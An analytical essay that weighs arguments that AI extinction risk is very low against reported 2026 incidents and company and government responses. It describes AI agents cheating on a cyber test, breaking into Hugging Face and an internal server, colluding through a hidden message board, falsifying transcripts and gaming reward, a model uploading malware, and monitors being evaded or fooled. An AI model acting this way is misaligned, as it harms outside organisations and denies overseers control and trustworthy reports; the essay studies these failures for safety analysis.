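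A reader commenting under *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* was very optimistic about staying safe with AI not much smarter than the smartest humans, but wasn't sure that Pope and Belrose were discussing anything beyond that. Shah would aim first for safe systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as people, then ask them to help with the next problems. This makes the task smaller, but people would rely on advice they couldn't fully check, so any fault they missed in the first systems could affect all the later ones.

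### Adoption is slow and institutions keep control

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to have large effects, but over decades. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the creation of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product, and describes a big gap between models and products.

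Applied to extinction, their view supports the following argument:

1. AI can do enormous harm only if it has access to important equipment, money or institutions.
2. Organisations adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because of their own procedures and because regulators make them.
3. During those decades, people can find faults, restrict what AI may do and withdraw systems that misbehave.
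4. People will therefore correct dangerous AI before it has enough access to kill everyone.

This argument is more convincing than the XPT teams' assertion that nobody would give AI control of anything dangerous, because it explains what would hold people back. It also makes the forecasters' errors about AI ability less worrying, because Narayanan and Kapoor regard exam and benchmark results as poor guides to real-world effects. AI could win mathematics medals ten years earlier than forecast without running power stations that much sooner.

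But slow adoption in hospitals and power stations does little to limit how an AI developer uses its own system. The developer can use it for programming and research without waiting for regulators or cautious customers. If a dangerous system could steal money or copy itself from the developer's computers, the first premise would still be true, because the AI would need access, but nobody would have to grant that access.

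*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism, because people could learn little from decades of slow adoption about what a much more capable system might do later.

Several writers have pointed to later opportunities to stop AI. Swoboda and colleagues combine their remarks into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to do most of the following:

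- build it
- give up control of the resources it needs
- develop a fully automated economy
- give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- fail to switch it off

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people can avoid the danger simply by not building a malevolent computer with universal power. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, though mainly because people might misuse it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie make a more detailed argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so it would have a reason to keep people alive until machines could do all of that work. People could reconsider at many points before then.

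Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence exists are nearly worthless. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. Much of this follows from their definition, since a system that greatly exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking would presumably also outthink them about how to shut it down. Their objection doesn't rule out stopping a somewhat weaker system, which is what people who expect gradual progress have in mind.

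Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision whether to build superintelligence more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. The researchers doubt that people would do either, because AI systems have developed abilities that nobody predicted and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. But the laboratories refused the pause before any AI had done great damage, so their refusal is weak evidence of how they would respond to a frightening accident.

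More fundamentally, the argument's conclusion, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, is only that humans have the *ability* to prevent a disaster. Someone can accept every premise and still think that people will probably fail to use that ability. A forecast below 1% requires people to use it in time almost every time it is needed.

### Earlier technologies and the first critical failure

The most familiar argument for societal correction is that people have dealt with other dangerous technologies:

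1. People have built other technologies that could kill on a large scale.
2. They responded with treaties, bans, taboos and safer designs, and humanity is still here.
3. AI is similar to those technologies in the ways that made them controllable.
4. People will therefore probably control AI too.

Cappelen and colleagues take the second premise seriously. They mention international agreements against chemical weapons, the taboo against human cloning, and the end of airship development after the Hindenburg disaster. They also give examples on the other side. Cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, but governments have banned neither cars nor most polluting devices.

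A larger accident seems more likely to persuade people to ban AI, but is less likely to happen. It seems that people must also be able to see that AI caused the accident, and must not think a small change to the system would have prevented it. That last condition is hard to meet, because engineers can nearly always suggest one. The change may solve the problem, but if it doesn't, it may remove the pressure for a ban while the danger remains.

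The third premise is the weakest. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay aimed mainly at people who give high estimates, argues that extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths are not evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. The same objection applies to reassuring comparisons, such as citing chemical weapons as evidence that people will control AI.

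In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's most worried reviewers, argue that people will not survive the first critical failure. Engineers have made aircraft and reactors safer by studying failures that left someone alive to study them, but a critical failure of an AI that can overpower everyone would leave no one to study it. Developers would have practised only on AIs too weak to overpower everyone, and methods that worked on those might not work on a stronger one. Swoboda and colleagues also say that humanity likely gets only one chance if superintelligence poses an existential risk.

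This is a strong objection to arguments from past technologies, because people largely learned to correct those technologies after disasters. But it doesn't show that the first attempt must fail. Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, after earlier missions had tested almost every other part of the journey. If AI improves gradually, the last system that couldn't overpower humanity may be very similar to the first one that could, and developers may have fixed the important faults by then. However, an AI system might behave differently during tests, which the Moon could not do.

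The disagreement is mostly about how much developers can learn from systems that are too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think very little of what developers learn will carry over to dangerous systems. Shah thought a good deal would, but he also told AI Impacts that historical case studies could change his mind about how AI researchers handle problems.

### How much confidence a very low estimate needs

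Forecasters usually have to defend a story about how AI destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues ask instead for stories about how humanity survives, and they find four:

- **Technical plateau:** Scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** People ban it.
- **Alignment:** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
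- **Oversight:** Some AI does have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Societal correction mainly supports the ban story, while default controllability supports the alignment and oversight stories. Each story is a layer of protection, and disaster requires all four to fail, so its probability is found by multiplying, as in Carlsmith's chain of premises. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 6.25%. At 90% per layer, it is 0.01%, but Cappelen and colleagues think 90% is too optimistic given the difficulties facing each story.

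They argue that anyone who gives AI a 20% chance of becoming extremely powerful must also give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of working to keep the risk at 5% or below. For the risk to be 0.38%, that chance would need to be 98%. They don't claim to know the right numbers.

That comparison is a little unfair to the superforecasters. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of several thousand years, and count near-extinction and loss of human autonomy as disasters. A closer test is the 1% chance of extinction by 2100 that superforecasters gave when they assumed AGI by 2070. If AGI is powerful enough to be dangerous, the technical plateau has already failed, and the other three layers have to explain the 1%. Suppose a ban has a 30% chance of working, the figure Cappelen and colleagues use for someone who finds a ban the most plausible story. Alignment and oversight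 could then have these chances of failing:

| Layer | Chance that it fails if the earlier ones have failed | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 70% | 70% |
| Alignment | 12% | 8.4% |
| Oversight | 12% | 1.0% |

A forecaster who accepts this division needs to be 88% confident in alignment and 88% confident in oversight. The confidence in oversight is harder to justify, because it applies when powerful AI already has goals that conflict with human survival. Someone who thinks oversight would be hopeless by then needs to be 98.6% confident in alignment alone.

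The difficulty of killing everyone lowers these requirements. At the XPT medians' ratio of one extinction for every 5.6 AI catastrophes, people need to keep the chance of catastrophe to about 5.6%, and 72% confidence in each of alignment and oversight is enough. The 2100 deadline lowers the requirements further, since some disasters might come later. A forecaster could reasonably hold views like these, but 72% is still a lot of confidence to have in oversight after alignment has failed. The published arguments support that confidence mainly by assuming that people will have seen the faults early.

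The shorter period also weakens one of the main objections to oversight. Cappelen and colleagues point out that people can miss warnings and off switches can fail, so even small risks add up over time. A risk of 0.1% a year becomes about 95% over 3,000 years, but only about 4% over forty. They use the long period again in reply to a critic, arguing that even nation-states pose serious risks of extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years. Their other objections to oversight don't depend on such a long period. New abilities may repeatedly appear before anyone has learned to control them, which could happen within a decade if progress is fast.

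Multiplying the probabilities that each survival story fails can bias the estimate of risk downward. Someone who divided survival into eight stories and gave each a 50% chance would get a risk of 0.39%, almost the same as the superforecasters' median, without being confident in any of the stories. Critics saw this problem, called the multiple-stage fallacy, in Carlsmith's argument.

A good forecasting record can't show that someone has judged such small chances correctly. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under a standard scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score. The superforecasters' record on elections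 and wars therefore gives little reason to prefer 0.38% to 1%.

The two beliefs about correction can also work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of them gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that AI safety work may have a hidden downside, and that some researchers should study how to turn accidents into support for a ban. They admit that a near-accident might be enough to persuade people.

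The story is invented, but it illustrates a problem with relying on both engineers and governments. If engineers fix small faults quickly, governments may not get the warnings they need. If the same engineers later fail to fix a large fault, the public will have had little reason to prepare for it. A forecaster who expects a warning shot to bring regulation therefore has to explain why developers would fail to prevent the warning shot but still be able to prevent the final disaster.

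## Tests and incidents as evidence that faults are noticed and fixed

AI developers failed to prevent several accidents in 2026. The developers' and outside investigators' accounts of what went wrong are better evidence of how engineers handle faulty AI than comparisons with airships or chemical weapons.

Default controllability is the claim that developers detect dangerous faults, do so before the faults cause harm, and make repairs that last. A company that finds a fault within an hour has still found it too late if its system has already broken into someone else's computers. If the company then blocks the route the system used but doesn't change the system itself, the repair may not last.

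A low forecast that relies on engineers needs all three claims to hold. Forecaster B, the invented forecaster whose estimate depended heavily on correction, gave developers a 10% chance of missing a fault or failing to fix it. To succeed 90% of the time, with equal success rates at each step, developers would have to detect about 96.5% of dangerous faults, catch 96.5% of those in time, and permanently repair 96.5% of the faults they caught in time.

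### Testing before release

In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Dean, one of the skeptics in the 2023 study, had expected testing to work this way, with the developer finding a fault before customers do and holding back the release because of it.

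The case gives less reason to think that faults are fixed. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within authorised scope. GPT-6.1 may still have been better than Sol, so the improvement was not necessarily lost, but it had not solved the problem in the next model.

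Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, got no such warning from its own tests. In 2026 it discovered four incidents in which Claude models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic admits that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits. It has since added such an exercise and expects other gaps remain.

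Even a well-designed test is hard to interpret if the model recognises it as a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models were increasingly doing this.

Claude Mythos 5 made nearly the opposite mistake, repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation while it uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python packages. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the kinder explanation that the model believed a false description of its environment. Anthropic had said much the same in July, but its later experiments count against this. When researchers re-ran the model from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

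A developer therefore can't assume that a model will behave well when it classifies its situation as a test. This also complicates tests of any repair. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the incident, newer Claude models took harmful actions only after correctly describing the environment as simulated.

### How long discovery took

The most serious incident began inside OpenAI, where AI agents (copies of a model that can take actions on a computer) were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In July 2026, while looking for ways to cheat on the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's September assessment and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

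| Incident | Began | Developer recognised it | Delay | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | By 26 May | Late May, by one team | Days at most | An OpenAI team, but the leaders who handled the July server takeover did not know its significance |
| OpenAI agents take control of an internal server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days | OpenAI's monitoring |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
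| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems | January | August | About 7 months | Anthropic, while preparing records for outside investigators |
| Three other Claude models attack real systems | From April | 24 July | Three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |

The delays have different explanations. Anthropic found the three later incidents within a day of starting to look, but it had not looked before 23 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

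The January incident took longer to find because the first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, had missed a set of records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of this larger search, and Claude may detect one kind of misbehaviour but miss another.

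OpenAI had more warning than its nine-day delay suggests. In May its agents started leaving one another notes on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages, although they were supposed to work separately. Later that month, a team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to agents using the server as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

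Someone at OpenAI had therefore noticed the fault, but this did not lead to a decision that would have prevented the harm. Forecasters who wrote that people would notice dangerous behaviour rarely distinguished between an employee noticing it and a company understanding it.

Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own AI, which sorted through security records and connected several suspicious signals. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know which model had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was its own system.

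Some reviewers of Carlsmith's argument had hoped that other AI would help people correct dangerous systems. Hugging Face's experience largely supports them. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safety filters blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used a model on their own computers and did in hours what would usually have taken days.

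Outside testers also found a fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection could not explain its behaviour.

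### A repair that lasted about a day

Shah had expected critics to object that researchers would only "hack around" a failure. OpenAI's first repair is a small example that closely fits this objection. By 4 July the agents had overloaded the package server until it stopped working. On 5 July investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and withdrew the shared password. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way onto the internet and built a new message board.

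The repair had changed the server but not the model. Some of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased during one of the training runs that produced this model. Training had sometimes unintentionally rewarded such behaviour because it led to a correct answer. In one task, an agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate and received a high score, because the score did not depend on how the agent got the answer.

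The server repair also did not remove secret keys that earlier agents had left in storage. On 19 July, agents running on a different model, with a different training history, found the keys and used them to regain administrator access. The problem had therefore persisted beyond the model that created it.

The people who made the July repair thought they were dealing with an ordinary security breach, so it would be unfair to treat it as OpenAI's considered answer to misaligned AI. After the link to Hugging Face became clear, OpenAI withdrew the research model and kept many other research projects paused until it could move them to more secure environments. It also strengthened its monitoring and changed its training. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, did not assess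 these repairs because they were outside its agreed scope. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigations into whether a developer's planned fixes reliably address the causes of misbehaviour.

### Whether later models behave better

Anthropic's assessment contains better evidence on this question, because its researchers tested newer models on a version of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing) had generally declined across its released models, and that additional alignment training reduced it.

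That is a real improvement, but a harmful action in nearly a third of runs would be alarming in a system with access to anything important. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as unusually bad on these measures, so later models might have looked better even if no repair had worked. The researchers could not find a definitive cause in the training, so it is harder to know whether they removed the cause or whether the behavior could return.

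The newest of the three models that Anthropic first investigated may have stopped its attack by chance. Anthropic had pointed out that this model stopped after identifying its target as real, while the oldest continued. That result, from July, fitted the hope that more capable models would behave more responsibly. But when the researchers re-ran the newest model from different points in its transcript, it continued the attack in most cases.

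The company also withdrew its July explanation that the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, which had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. To its credit, the company noticed the error in its own diagnosis and corrected it within about six weeks. But if it had not gone back to the transcripts, it might have repaired the internet connection and considered the matter largely closed.

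Neither fault was new. Anthropic had already described milder cases of reckless actions and biased reasoning in earlier models, including one in which a model justified fixing prices in a simulated business. OpenAI had written about AI that cheats to obtain rewards a decade before its agents attacked Hugging Face. These earlier reports support Shah's expectation that weaker systems would reveal the faults of stronger ones. The more serious versions that both companies encountered later count against his further expectation that developers would then remove those faults.

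### Automated repair of known faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI could do much of the repair work itself. They chose ten faults that people already know how to measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Most experiments used small open models with roughly two to seven billion weights. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain the faulty model, and tried them. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

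A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five benchmarks for the fault. On each benchmark, the score was the share of possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so a method that closed half of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. This discourages methods that fix one visible symptom and ignore the rest. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

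For all ten faults, the top method improved results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better in almost every comparison. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over in this way. Developers can therefore do better by using several different tests when they repair a fault, because relying on one is likely to produce the superficial fix that Shah's critics feared.

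The agents' ideas also did better than those of 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. Chen and colleagues caution that the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. If repair becomes this cheap, developers may fix many faults that they would otherwise tolerate.

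But the agents began with a description of the fault and several ways to measure it. OpenAI and Anthropic had neither when their models first attacked real organisations. The experiment is strong evidence that developers can reduce a known fault, but it did not test whether they will discover an unknown one.

It is also only indirect evidence that repairs last. The researchers retrained each larger model with the same method, which shows that they could repeat the repair. A developer would also need to know whether a repaired model stays repaired after months of further training that rewards persistence and success. In an early trial on a preliminary version of Opus 4.8, a large commercial model, about 2,400 training examples were enough to bring its scores close to those of the released version. Those scores covered the same ten faults, so they don't measure whether the repair lasts through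 further training.

A monitor caught the automated researchers cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the test, or concealed that they had broken a rule. The monitor could look for this because the rules were clear and the code was available. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such clear measure of success. Even honest automated researchers could then produce convincing work with mistakes that nobody notices, and developers would wrongly believe that the next system was safe.

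### Two readings of the incidents

A skeptic from the 2023 study could find plenty of support in this record. Every known fault was survivable, and developers learned from each one. This looks much like the trial and error that Teshi described. The Claude models never tried to conceal their actions, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing goals beyond the exercise. Anthropic also calculated that the filters on one of its released products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses for customers could reduce its models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

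The companies had switched those safeguards off to measure what the models could do. This is reasonable in a secure laboratory, but it meant the newest and least understood models had the weakest controls. The commercial argument for controllability doesn't apply here either. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so no customer could have complained about it or stopped paying.

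The attack also counts against the hope that AI systems will restrain one another. METR and Redwood estimated that about 1,200 agents used the secret message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Stella and Kim's 2023 argument about mutual restraint concerned systems with different interests. These agents ran on closely related models and faced similar impossible tasks, so they had little reason to oppose one another. But the same will often be true when a company runs thousands of copies of one model.

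People who expect control to fail later would also have predicted survivable incidents in 2026. Soares, for instance, thinks the danger comes when a system is capable enough to win, and none of these systems was close to that. The incidents therefore give little reason to prefer either his view or the skeptics', though they show that detection was slow.

They also involved agents that made little effort to hide from people. The agents crashed a server, set off alarms and discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning (the text a model produces while working through a task), but they did try to fool the automated scorer. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the records that its scorers and monitors see. This disagreement is unresolved because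 the outside investigators did not check OpenAI's report and had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

A model's written reasoning is useful to investigators only while it reveals what the model is doing. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads this reasoning, on the company's earlier incidents. The monitor missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive a monitor. A second Anthropic system, which blocks actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. This is a good reason to use several kinds of monitoring, although each must recognise the behaviour as harmful.

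OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

OpenAI's other results for Astra were better. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, the company's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. This probably reflects some real improvement, since Astra also did better on tests of its actions. But a halved count is ambiguous when the model has become harder to monitor. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 80 cases. If the monitor catches 40 cases for a newer model, that model may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still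 catching 80% of cases, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40%.

One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. This guess about future systems gets some support from the Astra tests, which examined what monitors miss when a model tries to evade them. The tests don't show that Astra would try to evade monitors without being told to. If later models do so, a fall in known incidents could mean that developers have fixed the fault or that they no longer detect it.

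## Company and government responses as evidence of correction

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly repaired their own systems. Societal correction requires more, because a careful developer can't stop a careless one. For law, public reaction or coordination to prevent a disaster, four things have to happen:

1. People recognise a warning as a sign of a larger danger.
2. Someone with the authority to act on it does so.
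3. The action binds competitors as well as the developer that caused the alarm.
4. The action lasts until someone has removed the danger.

The skeptics in the 2023 study mostly described the first two. Hank, for instance, expected people to try to stop an AI that did more and more harm, but such an attempt can consist of one company pausing its own work for two weeks while its rivals continue.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

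After learning that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for its latest models intended for release.

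During OpenAI's August pause, smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these flaws and,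 as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports, barred its leading models from the internet during training.

The September pause is some of the best evidence for the skeptics' view of how people respond. The incident that led to it was far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, yet OpenAI stopped more of its work, so the company had apparently become more easily alarmed.

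OpenAI's new monitoring rules may matter more than either pause. If a monitor detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, before these rules, staff looked into an alarm and advised that the test could continue. The burden of proof is now on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI accepts a considerable increase in computing power for this monitoring, roughly 20% on top of what the monitored work uses.

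But the repairs were incomplete. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did could not have relied on that announcement to learn promptly that the pause had ended.

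The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If there are five years between the first clear warning and the first system that could do irreversible harm, 25 more days would lengthen that period by a little over 1%. The pauses were long enough to fix some servers, but they gave governments hardly any more time to pass a law.

OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, listed GPT-6.2 Astra among the company's new models. This would be an example of correction if the later model stays within its scope more reliably. The release alone doesn't show that it does, since commercial pressure could have produced the same schedule.

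### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic also stopped some of its work. In August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it acted before any law required it to.

In February, however, Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to stop. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

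This policy is reasonable for a company that thinks a less careful rival would overtake it, but it makes the promise weakest in a close race, when every developer has the strongest reason to cut corners. It also makes a pause depend on rivals' progress as well as on the danger, so a company could find the same fault on two occasions and pause only when its rivals were behind.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to address this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and seeking global cooperation. The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Both companies thus committed to the part of the plan that doesn't require anyone to slow down. By November, OpenAI had some evaluators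 in place, whom Zvi describes as "somewhat embedded".

Evaluators could make a slowdown easier to arrange later, because companies are more likely to keep an agreement if outsiders can tell who has broken it. But while evaluators help people recognise a warning, they can't make a company act on it unless someone gives them that authority.

### Voluntary rules in Washington

The United States government has mostly asked companies to cooperate. On 2 June President Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly bars using this arrangement to require licences or approval before release.

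The government went a little further after the summer's incidents. On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering giving it legal force.

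In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. The companies are also to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

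These steps are faster and more specific than sceptics of voluntary agreements might have expected. They also address the right kind of fault, since the controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. But a signatory to the accord that misses a date breaks no law, and developers that didn't sign, including all the Chinese ones, have made no commitments under it. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI when he signed the accord. An official who wanted to turn it into an order to stop training would have to overcome the president's stated policy.

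### Bills that would miss the July attack

Congress has considered stronger measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In November, more than two dozen House members formed a caucus on AI safety (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

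The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It looks like the most relevant of these proposals because Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, and defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents began their attack during a test, and the company had not released the model that led it.

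The American AI Security Act would also probably have missed it. The bill, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency up to 60 days to review powerful models before their first release, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a company could release its model anyway if the agency missed the deadline. A review before release can't prevent an attack during training, and this one would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, not whether it obeys its developers.

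Anthropic has written its own bill, which does cover models that escape their developers' control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to report serious incidents and accept regular outside reviews. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Department of Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. OpenAI would presumably have had to report the July attack, but the government could have stopped the model only by showing that something much worse was likely to follow.

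The gap exists because most of these proposals assume that AI becomes dangerous when a company releases it. The incidents of 2026 happened earlier, while companies were training and testing their models. A revised version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, may do better. It would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

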